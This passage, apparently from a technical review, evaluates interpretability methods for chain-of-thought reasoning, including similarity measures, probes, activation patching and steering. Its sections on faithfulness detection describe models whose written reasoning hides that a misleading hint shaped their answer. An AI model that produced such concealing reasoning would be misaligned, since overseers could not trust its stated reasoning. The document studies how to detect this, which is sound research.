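In a hypothetical example, four problems have two-dimensional states. The state for a problem about eggs is at (0, 0), one about apples is at (1, 0), one about a train is at (4, 0) and one about a bus is at (4, 2). An edit moves the apples state to (3, 0) and leaves the others in place.

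| Pair | Original distance | Rank | Edited distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eggs, apples | 1.00 | 1 | 3.00 | 4 |
| eggs, train | 4.00 | 5 | 4.00 | 5 |
| eggs, bus | 4.47 | 6 | 4.47 | 6 |
| apples, train | 3.00 | 3 | 1.00 | 1 |
| apples, bus | 3.61 | 4 | 2.24 | 3 |
| train, bus | 2.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |

The ranks differ by 3, 2 and 1 for the pairs that include apples, so the squared differences sum to 14. Spearman's rank correlation is then $1 - 6 \cdot 14 / (6 \cdot 35)$, or 0.60.

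Suppose a different edit rotates all four original states by 90 degrees about the origin and adds 10 to both coordinates. Every state moves by more than 12 units, but the distances between them stay the same, so the score is 1.

With Euclidean distance, the RSA score stays the same if the edit rotates, shifts or uniformly scales every problem's state in the same way. With cosine distance, rotation and scaling still leave the score unchanged, but a shift changes it by changing the angles between states. Correlation distance, another common choice, first subtracts the mean of each state's components, so even a rotation can change the score.

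This tolerance is useful in brain research, where nobody knows which neuron in one animal corresponds to which in another. *Representational geometry* explains that comparing dissimilarities makes such a mapping unnecessary. In two runs of the same model, the units already correspond. The model's later layers also have fixed weights, so they respond differently to rotated states even when the RSA score is perfect. A study of edits should therefore report RSA alongside the plain distance.

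The six distances in the example come from only four states, so a standard significance test, which treats them as independent, is invalid. Nili and colleagues' toolbox can instead shuffle the item labels in one matrix and recalculate the correlation. With four problems, only 24 orders are possible, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. Even a significant result would mean little, because two runs of one model on nearly the same text are bound to be related. Comparing how much the corrupted step and a paraphrase each lower the score is more useful.

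### What pushes the score up

Positions before the edit always score exactly 1, so including them raises the average. The choice of tokens also determines what the score measures. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares a model's fast and slow thinking with a related score, but only on the tokens of the question. This makes the two modes comparable but leaves out the reasoning that the model writes afterwards. If the edit is to the reasoning trace, scoring only the question tokens would always give 1, because they come before the edit.

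Taking several tokens from each problem also inflates the score, though less obviously. In both runs, two states from the same problem are usually closer together than two states from different problems. Suppose every pair within a problem is closer than every pair across problems, and the edit has otherwise scrambled the distances completely. If within-problem pairs make up a fraction $p$ of all pairs, the expected rank correlation is about $3p(1-p)$. For 20 tokens from each of 10 problems, $p$ is 0.095 and the score is about 0.26. With 20 tokens from each of only four problems, the score is about 0.55, even though the edit has preserved nothing about how the problems are arranged relative to each other. Using one state per problem, or the average of each problem's states, avoids this.

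Subject matter can also hide an edit's effect. Both runs include the question, so the states for a problem about eggs probably remain far from those for one about trains, even if the edit changes the arithmetic. The effect is more likely to show in a set of problems with identical wording and different numbers.

### When similarity scores and behaviour disagree

Most published criticism concerns a close relative of RSA, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). For CKA, the researcher subtracts the average state in each run and then takes inner products between the states of every two problems. If $K_{ij}$ are the inner products in the original run and $L_{ij}$ those in the edited run, then

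$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

The apples edit scores 0.81 on this measure and 0.60 on RSA, so values from the two are not interchangeable.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed CKA in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, after showing that some older measures are meaningless when each state has more numbers than there are data points. Those measures give the same result after any invertible linear transformation, and with so few points such a transformation can turn almost any arrangement into any other. Only rotation and uniform scaling leave CKA unchanged, but small samples inflate its value. For two unrelated sets of $n$ random states with $d$ numbers each, it is about $d/(d+n)$, or 0.98 with 100 problems and 4,096 numbers per state. Real hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions,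 which weakens the effect. RSA avoids this inflation by leaving out the diagonal of the matrices, which causes it. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), most versions of CKA needed about 10,000 images to give stable values for vision models. The experiments on reasoning traces described so far used at most a few thousand problems, and often only hundreds.

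Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether similarity scores respond to changes that matter. They took the states in BERT's last layer and deleted their principal components, the directions along which the states vary, starting with those along which they vary least. After each deletion they measured how well a linear classifier could still read a sentence's sentiment from the states. Its accuracy was 80 per cent before any deletion, and guessing would give 50. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two BERT models trained from different random starting points.

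| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one set of states to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Projection-weighted CCA, one of the older measures, looks best in this table but failed in another way. It gave a lower similarity score to the seventh layers of two differently initialised models than to the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

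CKA did not detect the loss because the directions with the most variation dominate it. Ding and colleagues did not test RSA, but Euclidean distances depend mostly on the same directions, so it probably has the same weakness. If the difference between 30 and 32 eggs lies along a direction with little variation, an edit could change the number used in the next step while the score stays near 1.

All three measures had average rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.58 with differences in behaviour across the language tests. But for 100 BERT models that differed in accuracy on unfamiliar sentences containing numbers, the correlations were only 0.03 to 0.12.

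Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the opposite failure in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They took an image classifier's last-layer states for 10,000 images and shifted the states for one class in a direction that kept the classes just as separable. CKA quickly fell towards 0, even though one linear classifier still sorted both versions with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Moving the state for a single image far enough also lowered CKA.

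Davari and colleagues then retrained a network to produce CKA values they had chosen. Its accuracy was 85.9 per cent at first, 85.5 per cent after they made all its layers look alike by CKA, and 85.4 per cent after they made them look as different as possible. They also made its chart of layer similarities resemble a goblin and a carrot, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They say they don't mean to discredit CKA, since such changes may not arise in many applications, and they recommend using several measures together.

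A single outlier affects rank-based RSA less, because each of the $N$ problems appears in only $2/N$ of the pairs and ranks limit how much it can contribute. But the score can still fall when a whole group of states shifts, even if the states represent every quantity as before. For example, this happens if the model detects the false sum in half the problems and detection moves all those states in a shared direction, away from the other half.

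Later work has done more to extend these tests than to settle the dispute. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, correlates similarity scores with differences in accuracy, as Ding and colleagues did, and adds tests in which the design of the experiment determines which models should count as similar. A researcher could test similarity measures on edits in the same way, by making edits of varying severity, measuring how much each changes the probability of the answer, and checking whether the similarity score ranks them in the same order.

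### What a probe can read

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one chosen fact from a hidden state $h$. For a yes-or-no fact, a linear probe computes $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. Ye and colleagues used RSA and probes on their corrupted traces.

In the egg problem, a researcher could train a probe on many original runs to predict the number of eggs collected, then apply it after the false "15 × 2 = 32". If the probe outputs 32 at a later token, the state matches the text. If it outputs 30, the state still encodes the correct value, which the model can work out from the question. The researcher has to score the probe against both numbers, because scoring it only against 30 would not distinguish 32 from any other wrong output. At the edited token itself, the probe might only identify the numeral.

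The probe can be less accurate on the edited run even when the states still contain the information. If the edit adds the same vector $c$ to every state, the probe's input to $\sigma$ always changes by $w \cdot c$. This can make the probe give the same prediction for every problem, even though the differences between problems are intact. If a second probe trained on edited runs succeeds where the first fails, the information is still present in another form. Both probes need testing on unseen problems, because a linear probe with 4,096 inputs can generally fit any labels on 4,096 training states.

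Equal probe accuracy in both runs is also limited evidence that the states encode the same information. Ding and colleagues found that models whose states had similar probe accuracy often performed very differently on unfamiliar data.

A probe's success also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Davari and colleagues point out that changes perpendicular to a layer's weight vectors have no effect on that layer. A probe could still read a fact stored along such a direction. A probe can also find a quantity that the model never calculated. If a state encodes two numbers linearly, a linear probe can read their sum, whether or not the model has added them. The difficulty direction that Gjølbye and colleagues steered along may encode information that the model doesn't use. To show that the model uses the information, an experimenter has to change the state and check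 how the answer responds.

### Following decoded words along the trace

A probe finds only what its designer looks for. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate hidden states into words and follow those words through the layers and along the trace. Their translation uses a recent method, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in a state at layer $\ell$ affects the final-layer states at the same position and later ones:

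$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{t',L}}{\partial h_{t,\ell}}\right]$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, and the average is over ordinary text, in this case 1,000 Wikipedia passages. Combined with the model's output matrix, $J_\ell$ gives every word a direction at every layer. The more closely a state points along a word's direction, the more it inclines the model to write that word.

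Wang and colleagues divided each trace into five equal phases and averaged the states at the ends of sentences and clauses for each layer and phase. For questions that had both a faithful and an unfaithful trace, they subtracted one average from the other at each layer and phase and looked for the words that best matched the difference. A simple classifier then used the strength of these words, where they appeared, and whether they changed in a consistent direction across layers and phases.

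The traces came from two collections. In BonaFide, every question includes a misleading hint, and every trace ends in the answer that the hint suggests. A trace counts as faithful if it describes using the hint. In FaithCoT-Bench, which supplied the other four datasets, experts read each trace and judged whether it was faithful. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing would score 0.50. For these results, Qwen3-4B processed the traces.

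| Dataset | Traces | Unfaithful | Decoded words | Last-token probe | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonaFide | 1,016 | 889 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| AQuA | 354 | 81 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| LogiQA | 400 | 127 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| TruthfulQA | 389 | 109 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| HLE-Bio | 161 | 65 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

The method averages 0.75 with Qwen3-4B and 0.74 with Llama-3.1-8B, about nine points above the best single alternative for each model. With Qwen3-4B, the average lead is only about four points when the method is compared with the best alternative on each dataset. Part of that lead may come from differences in how the methods were tested. Wang and colleagues reported the best-scoring configuration of their own method but used one fixed layer for the probes. They also gave the rarer class extra weight only in their own classifier, which matters when seven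 in eight traces are unfaithful. AUROC, the chance that a random faithful trace scores higher than a random unfaithful one, does not depend on the classifier's threshold. On BonaFide, one of the simple probes had a higher AUROC than the decoded words, 0.90 to 0.88.

It is also unclear what the classifier detects. On BonaFide, the words that set faithful traces apart include "text", "provided" and "statement". A trace that admits to following the provided hint is likely to contain such language, and this wording may be why its states point towards those words. Ten models wrote the BonaFide traces, but Wang and colleagues recorded the hidden states of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B as they processed the text. These states can reflect what happened inside the model that wrote a trace only as far as the text reveals it. The study lacks a comparison with a classifier trained on the text alone with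 the same labels. The language-model judge is a poor substitute, because it was not trained on these labels and had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

There is some evidence of a more general signal. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on one FaithCoT-Bench dataset and applied it unchanged to another, it kept 88 to 90 per cent of its balanced accuracy, or roughly three-fifths of its advantage over the 0.50 expected from guessing. The classifier therefore has not merely memorised one subject, but it could be detecting a writing style that the datasets share.

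### A learned space for good and bad traces

In *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report that faithful and unfaithful traces occupy different regions of a learned space. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each text and reduced it to 32 numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it with an estimate of its own uncertainty. They trained the network without the faithfulness labels, so it was not optimized to separate the two groups.

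The texts came from RFEval, a collection of 7,186 problems in seven areas, each with a deliberately flawed line of reasoning. According to the paper's appendix, the model received only the problem for faithful traces, but it also received an answer hint or a hallucinated response for unfaithful ones. This added text alone could separate the two groups, even if their reasoning were equally faithful. Since the autoencoder learns whatever variation is prominent, the presence of a hint is an obvious candidate for what it learned.

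Lv and colleagues built a score from this space that combines the autoencoder's uncertainty about the final state with a measure of irregular changes in the model's uncertainty about its answer after each part of the trace. They tested it on other collections, which avoids the mismatch in inputs. The table shows the score's AUROC, with the best of seven competing methods in brackets. In every case, the best competitor was a classifier trained on hidden states.

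| Reading model | MATH | OlympiadBench | LogiQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 (0.81) | 0.79 (0.76) | 0.60 (0.55) | 0.80 (0.75) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 (0.81) | 0.82 (0.82) | 0.54 (0.51) | 0.71 (0.65) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.90 (0.88) | 0.83 (0.80) | 0.56 (0.50) | 0.66 (0.61) |

The score does well on the two mathematics columns, which measure whether it detects errors in reasoning. Only LogiQA and TruthfulQA have faithfulness labels, and on LogiQA the score is barely better than chance. This fits Lv and colleagues' definition of "observable" faithfulness, which requires the written reasoning to be valid, grounded in evidence and consistent with the answer. They treat whether the trace reflects what caused the answer as a separate question. In their example of an unfaithful trace, the model calculates that the square of the shortest distance from a curve to the origin is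 16, then gives 16 as the distance instead of 4. The answer is wrong, but the trace may still be an accurate report of the model's reasoning.

A fairer test of faithfulness would use the same kind of prompt, including a hint, for every trace and record the states of the model that wrote it. Running each problem several times without the hint would show whether the hint changed the answer. The traces that do not mention the hint could then be divided into those that followed it and those where it made no difference. If a classifier trained on the states could separate these two groups and one trained on the text could not, its success would be hard to attribute to the wording of the traces or the way the examples were made.

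## Testing whether the changed states carry the answer

A false "15 × 2 = 32" can move the hidden states a long way, change the shape of their path and cause errors in a probe's output while the model still answers 72. Measures of distance, shape and content therefore don't show whether the changed states affect the answer. Activation patching tests this by copying hidden states from one run into another and recording how the probability of each answer changes.

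### Activation patching step by step

In the egg problem, patching takes five steps:

1. Run the model on the original trace and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the edited trace and record the logits for 72 and 78.
3. Run the edited trace again, but after layer 16 replace the state at "32" with the saved state at "30". Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Record the two logits again.
5. Repeat this for other layers, other positions and control states.

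If $M$ is the logit for 72 minus the logit for 78, the share of the original margin that the patch restores is

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{edited}}}{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{edited}}}$$

Suppose the margin is 4 in the original run, −3 in the edited run and 0.5 after the patch. Then $R$ is 0.5, but the written answer would switch from 78 back to 72, which on its own would suggest a complete recovery. Some models write numbers one digit at a time. Since 72 and 78 both start with 7, the margin for such a model has to come from the second digit.

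Some results follow from the architecture alone. Replacing the states at every position after a given layer with those from the original run always reproduces the original answer, because the later layers compute only from those states. Replacing a state in the trace after the last layer never affects an answer later in the sequence, because no attention block follows to pass the change to later positions.

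### Sufficient, necessary and used

Copying states from the original run into the edited run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the answer. Copying states from the edited run into the original run tests whether the answer depends on the states they replace. The two tests can give different results. If the model stores the value 30 at two positions and can use either one, restoring one in the edited run recovers the answer, but replacing one in the original run doesn't change it. If the model needs both, replacing either one changes the answer, and restoring only one doesn't recover it.

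Neither result establishes that the model relies on those states in an ordinary run, because any activation intervention can have side effects. A better test is to replace the state with one that the model naturally produces at the same place in another run, and to predict the new answer. If we put the state from the "32" run into the run whose text contains "30", a model that calculates from this state should move towards 78. Almost any damage can make the original answer, 72, less likely, but few kinds would favour 78 over all other numbers.

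| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| States from a reasoning run produce the right answer in a run without reasoning | The states are sufficient in that setting | Whether ordinary runs use them; whether the model worked out the answer afterwards |
| Removing states from a reasoning run spoils the answer | That run needed them | Whether the damage was general |
| The answer survives the removal | That run did not need them at that layer | Whether another position holds a copy, or later tokens had already read them |
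| A natural state with a different value produces the matching new answer | The run uses that value | Whether the same holds for other steps and problems |

### Replacing the states of the trace

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, test whether a model needs the states at the trace positions. They give it one prompt with a question, a piece of reasoning and the answer, and another with only the question and the answer. The reasoning comes from the dataset, not from the model. At each layer, they replace the states at the trace positions with states from the run without reasoning, and measure how far the log-probability of the reference answer $y$ falls:

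$$\Delta_{\text{trace}} = \max\big(0,\; \log P(y) - \log P(y \mid \text{trace positions replaced})\big)$$

As a placebo, they replace the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the trace and average the resulting drop, $\Delta_{\text{control}}$, over several draws. The two drops give the CoT Mediation Index:

$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_{\text{trace}} - \Delta_{\text{control}})}{\max(\Delta_{\text{trace}} + \Delta_{\text{control}},\; 0.001)}$$

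They set the index to 0 if the drops add up to less than 0.0001.

Drops of 0.3 and 0.1 give an index of 0.5, and so do drops of 3 and 1. If the control drop is 0, a trace drop of 0.002 gives the maximum index of 1, even though the answer has become only 0.2 per cent less likely. The index therefore measures how unequal the two drops are, and is a poor measure of how much the answer depends on the trace.

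The main test used 20 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which need several facts to answer. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | Mean index | Layers with a positive average | Share of all values above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.1230 | 0–31 | 27.03% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.0820 | 1, 2, 4, 8, 10, 12, 14–16, 21–31 | 12.66% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0555 | 0–8, 26, 27 | 8.21% |
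| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.0452 | 2–6, 8–14, 25–29, 33–35 | 5.14% |
| DialoGPT-large | 0.0137 | 0–2 | 1.94% |
| phi-2 | 0.0107 | 29–31 | 2.66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0107 | 29–31 | 2.66% |
| phi-1_5 | 0.0092 | 21, 22 | 1.25% |
| phi-4 | 0.0065 | 3–5, 38 | 0.75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0014 | 33 | 0.14% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0000 | none | 0.00% |

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues conclude that most models use the trace only in narrow bands of layers, and that some bypass it almost entirely. They also note that Phi-4-mini-reasoning scores far higher than phi-4, which is nearly four times as large but has no special training for reasoning.

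The numbers are too unreliable to support these conclusions. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, so 20 questions give 720 values, and 0.14 per cent of 720 is a single value. The mean of 0.0014 implies this value was about 1 and all the others were 0. The rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error.

Six of the eleven rows also list the model's last layer, where a change at a trace position cannot reach the answer. One possible cause is that when the program cannot find the trace in the prompt, it uses the last few tokens, which include the answer line. The patch may also have acted one layer earlier than the description implies.

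The placebo is also unreliable because its effect depends on which positions are drawn. The question comes first in both prompts, so its states are the same in both runs, and copying them changes nothing. If the random draw falls mostly on the question, the control drop is near 0, but if it includes the answer line, the drop may be large. The prompt without reasoning is also shorter, so many trace positions have no counterpart at the same place in it.

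A low index would not prove a bypass, even with a perfect placebo. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that later tokens may have already received information from the trace in earlier layers. If the answer line already contains "72" by layer 12, replacing the trace at layer 20 is too late to affect the answer.

The researchers tested a true and a false answer to each of ten TruthfulQA questions, which invite popular misconceptions, and found an index of 0 in 17 of the 20 cases. But these prompts contained no reasoning to bypass, only an instruction to think step by step. On 20 GSM8K problems whose prompts included a worked solution, the index for DialoGPT-large averaged 0.37 and ranged from 0 to 0.87. The researchers suggest that a model relies more on the trace when it is less confident, but in their results the rank correlation between the index and the improbability of the correct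 answer is only about 0.1.

### Copying reasoning states into a direct answer

Transferring states in the other direction tests sufficiency. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, had two models solve the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K step by step and saved the hidden states. They then gave the models the same problems but told them to write only the final number. In this second run, they replaced the state at the last token of the prompt with a state from the same layer of the reasoning run, and let the model continue for up to 400 tokens. They repeated this with the state from every token of the reasoning trace, at about half of the layers.

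| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with written reasoning | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct when answering directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one patch gives the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because each problem gets so many attempts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) reports an average of 172 tokens in Llama's traces on these problems. With 16 layers, that makes about 2,750 patches per problem. If each patch had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of success, 99.6 per cent of problems would have at least one successful patch.

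The success rates of individual patches are more informative. If patches had no effect, these rates would equal the accuracy of the direct run.

| Percentage of patches that succeed | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No effect (direct accuracy) | 8.7 | 19.8 |
| Early layers | 19.6 | 24.9 |
| Middle layers | 31.4 | 27.9 |
| Late layers | 30.0 | 33.8 |
| First quarter of the trace | 33.6 | 36.0 |
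| Last quarter of the trace | 22.0 | 23.2 |
| Verbs | 41.8 | 47.4 |
| Results of calculations | 19.2 | 11.9 |
| Numbers that enter a calculation | 13.2 | 11.5 |

The useful states lie mostly in the middle and late layers, early in the trace, and at verbs rather than numbers. These are strange places to find a solution. In the egg problem, the model has written no results by the end of the first quarter of the trace, except perhaps the 30.

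The patched models' outputs explain the pattern. When the patched Llama model wrote out its reasoning in full, 62.5 per cent of its answers were correct, compared with 10.8 per cent when it wrote only a number or a few words. Without any patch, 8.7 per cent were correct. Most successful patches therefore seem to have started the model reasoning, and it then worked out the answer in new text. When the model had room to write, patching at the best single combination of position and layer in the first quarter of the trace recovered up to 80 per cent of the problems, close to the model's normal accuracy with reasoning.

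The result for Qwen's last layer supports this explanation. Patches there succeeded 35.3 per cent of the time, more than at any other layer. But a patch after the last layer can affect only the choice of the first output token, because it doesn't change the cached vectors used to compute later tokens. Since the model always chose the most probable token, the patch only forced the answer to begin with a particular word from the trace, which a text edit could also have done.

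Mehrafarin and colleagues argue that the hidden states often contain the solution even when the written reasoning fails. Llama's reasoning ended in a wrong answer on 211 problems, and all but six of these had at least one patch that gave the right answer. On average, 12.6 per cent of the patches succeeded. But a patch that makes the model reason again also gives it a new attempt, which could produce the right answer even if the hidden states did not contain it. Zhou, Shah and colleagues got correct answers to some failed problems by inserting artificial vectors that contained no solution.

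Some successes may also be coincidences. One problem asks how much James pays for candles for his sons, aged 12 and 8, and the patched model wrote only "12". That is the correct price in dollars, but it is also the older son's age.

### Rotating the vector

To check that the content of the copied states matters, Mehrafarin and colleagues rotated them and kept their length:

$$\tilde h = \lVert h \rVert \left(\alpha\,\hat h + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\hat u\right)$$

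Here $\hat h$ is the original direction, $\hat u$ is a random direction perpendicular to it, and $\alpha$ is the cosine between the old and new vectors. They applied this to about 65,000 patches that had succeeded on 100 problems in Llama.

| Cosine with the original state | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that still succeed | 100% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

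They conclude that general disturbance accounts for about a fifth of the effect. However, they tested only patches that had already succeeded, so the 100 per cent in the first column is guaranteed. They left out the failed patches because noise might turn some of them into successes by chance, but a control has to count those successes. Across all patches, those with real states succeeded about 26 per cent of the time in Llama, and nobody knows the matching figure for random vectors.

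The gradual decline is better evidence. A vector turned by 41 degrees still succeeded in most cases, which would be unlikely if the original successes had been luck. So the direction of the state matters, but this may be because it makes the model start a sentence of reasoning, not because it carries the answer. Copying states from the trace of a different problem would distinguish these possibilities. If those states also led to correct answers, the states would not need to contain anything about the problem being solved.

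### Directions selected with the correct answer

In the follow-up study, Mehrafarin and Konstas extended the patching to 25 tasks, including StrategyQA and 23 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard. They call a state "recovering" if copying it into the direct run gives the correct answer and "failed" if it does not. For each question, they averaged the two groups and combined the averages $c^+$ and $c^-$ into a direction:

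$$d = c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$$

They then turned the last state of the direct prompt to point along $d$, without changing its length, and let the model answer.

| Mean accuracy over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| State turned towards $d$ | 85% | 86% |
| State turned towards the recovering average | 80% | 82% |
| State turned towards the failed average | 9% | 16% |
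| State turned towards one direction for the whole task | 46% | 50% |

With their own directions, the models used 19 tokens per question, compared with 197 and 245 for written reasoning. Of the questions that both the direct run and the reasoning run got wrong, Llama answered 64 per cent correctly with its directions and Qwen answered 70 per cent.

The method uses the correct answer to each question to build that question's direction, so these figures are not accuracies in the usual sense. If the correct answer is "True", the recovering states are those that made the model say "True", and their average will probably make it say "True" again. On Boolean Expressions, a set of true-or-false questions, Llama scored 100 per cent with the recovering average and wrote only about three tokens. With the failed average it scored 7 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Both results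 would follow if the directions simply encoded which answer to give.

An experimenter could test whether the changed states carry the answer by selecting states that led to a wrong one. If a direction computed from states that led to "False" made the model say "False" just as reliably, the method would be transferring whichever answer the experimenter selected.

Arithmetic is harder to explain this way, because the models usually had to calculate. On Multistep Arithmetic, Llama's accuracy rose from 0.4 per cent to 82 per cent, and it wrote short steps averaging 55 tokens. A single direction shared across the whole task still raised accuracy to 48 per cent, so much of the gain probably came from a general push to start calculating. On tasks other than Multistep Arithmetic and GSM8K, shared directions never raised accuracy by more than ten points. That fits the selection explanation, since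 averaging over questions with different answers would cancel whatever encodes a particular answer. When Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a model to predict each direction from the direct prompt alone, accuracy stayed at the level of direct answering.

In a separate test without this flaw, linear probes trained to distinguish recovering from failed states had an average AUROC on new questions of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen, where 0.5 is chance. States that work in a direct run therefore differ from those that don't in a way that generalizes across questions, and position in the trace explains only part of the difference.

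### Copying many attention heads at once

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) tested sufficiency and necessity on the same 32 simple word problems, using Qwen2.5-0.5B. They copied the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, instead of whole hidden states.

They copied each head's output at each token of the trace, one at a time, into a run without reasoning, at the point just after "The answer is". They grouped the results by part of speech, picked the three most effective heads for each group, and then copied the outputs of all the chosen heads at once. They measured the effect as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of the reasoning run. This divergence runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.693. The mean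 fell from 0.3865 to 0.2415, but individual problems varied greatly, with some at 0.002 and others at 0.63.

Outputs from a different problem's trace also reduced the divergence, though less. So part of what the heads transfer is not specific to the problem, which is consistent with the idea that patches can put a model into a reasoning mode. Dura and colleagues report that random activations did not reproduce the improvement. But they used the same measure to select the heads for each problem and to score them. The search with real activations also had more candidates, since each head could qualify through any of several parts of speech, while the random search tried only one vector per head.

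To test whether the selected heads were necessary, they set those heads' outputs to zero. They selected heads either by divergence or by $R$, the restored share of the answer margin. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 32 for each selection method, with divergence first.

| Heads set to zero | Bare equation | Direct answer | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10 | 21 |
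| Selected with the problem's own trace | 3 / 3 | 4 / 3 | 0 / 2 |
| Selected with random activations | 6 / 2 | 2 / 4 | 4 / 9 |
| Chosen at random | 11 | 5 | 12 |

In two of the six comparisons, heads selected with random activations did more damage than heads selected with real activations, by one problem for bare equations and two for direct answers. These differences are too small to show which heads matter more. With written reasoning, the heads selected from real traces did more damage under both measures, but even randomly chosen heads cut the score from 21 to 12.

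The first column further limits the conclusion because, without the selected heads, the model could hardly solve a bare sum such as 14 + 312, which involves no reasoning trace. The heads seem necessary for arithmetic or for giving answers in general. Dura and colleagues describe them as supporting several functions, including producing numbers, and not as a circuit for reasoning alone.

### Steering the path and watching the accuracy

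Gjølbye and colleagues steered a model along a direction related to difficulty and checked whether its path changed shape. Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, instead steered the path and observed the answers. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to label its steps and recorded the hidden state just before each label and the final-answer marker.

On GSM8K, the hidden state moved about as far early in correct solutions as in incorrect ones, but it moved farther at the end of correct ones. The mean distance between the states before steps 1 and 2 was 170.11 for correct solutions and 169.83 for incorrect ones. From the last step to the answer marker, it was 115.01 for correct solutions and 101.62 for incorrect ones. A classifier that used these late states and the changes between them predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.83 averaged over layers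 and 0.87 at the best layer. The state before the answer marker alone gave an average of 0.81, so including the changes added little.

Hard problems may lead both to different paths and to more errors, which could explain the difference in distance. Steering can test this. Sun and colleagues derive an ideal path from correct solutions, follow the model's states as it reasons, and push them back when they stray too far from that path. They also shorten or lengthen the trace by steering towards or away from the region associated with the end of reasoning. In related experiments, they steer the model or make it reason further only when a classifier predicts an error, and they report modest but consistent gains in accuracy.

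Intervening only on predicted errors can produce a gain even if the direction of the push doesn't matter. Suppose a disturbance corrects 20 per cent of wrong solutions and spoils 5 per cent of right ones. If 15 of 100 solutions are wrong, it corrects 3 and spoils about 4. If it is applied instead to 100 flagged solutions, 70 of them wrong, it corrects 14 and spoils 1 or 2. Adding random vectors of equal length to the same flagged solutions would show whether returning to the ideal path does any better. If it does, the position of the states affects the answer, though the model might still not use its distance from that path in ordinary runs.

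### Following the answer after each step

Patching usually measures the answer once, at the end. An answer-distribution trajectory records it after every step. If $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are the steps so far, the experimenter estimates

$$p_k(a) = P(\text{answer} = a \mid \text{question}, s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

for each possible answer $a$. In a hypothetical example, the model continues from the false 32 and writes its own later steps:

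| After | Original: 72 | Original: 78 | Edited: 72 | Edited: 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Step 1 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Step 2 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Step 3 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.97 |

Here the error shifts the answer in stages. If the trace had not affected the answer, 72 would have been likely throughout. If the model had detected the error, the probability of 78 might have risen briefly and then fallen.

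The experimenter can estimate $p_k$ by making the model answer immediately or by letting it finish many times and counting the answers. As Bogdan and colleagues found, the two methods can disagree about which steps matter. Counting finished answers has a useful property. Averaged over all the next steps the model might write, the new distribution equals the old one:

$$p_k(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid \text{question}, s_1, \dots, s_k)\; p_{k+1}(a \mid s)$$

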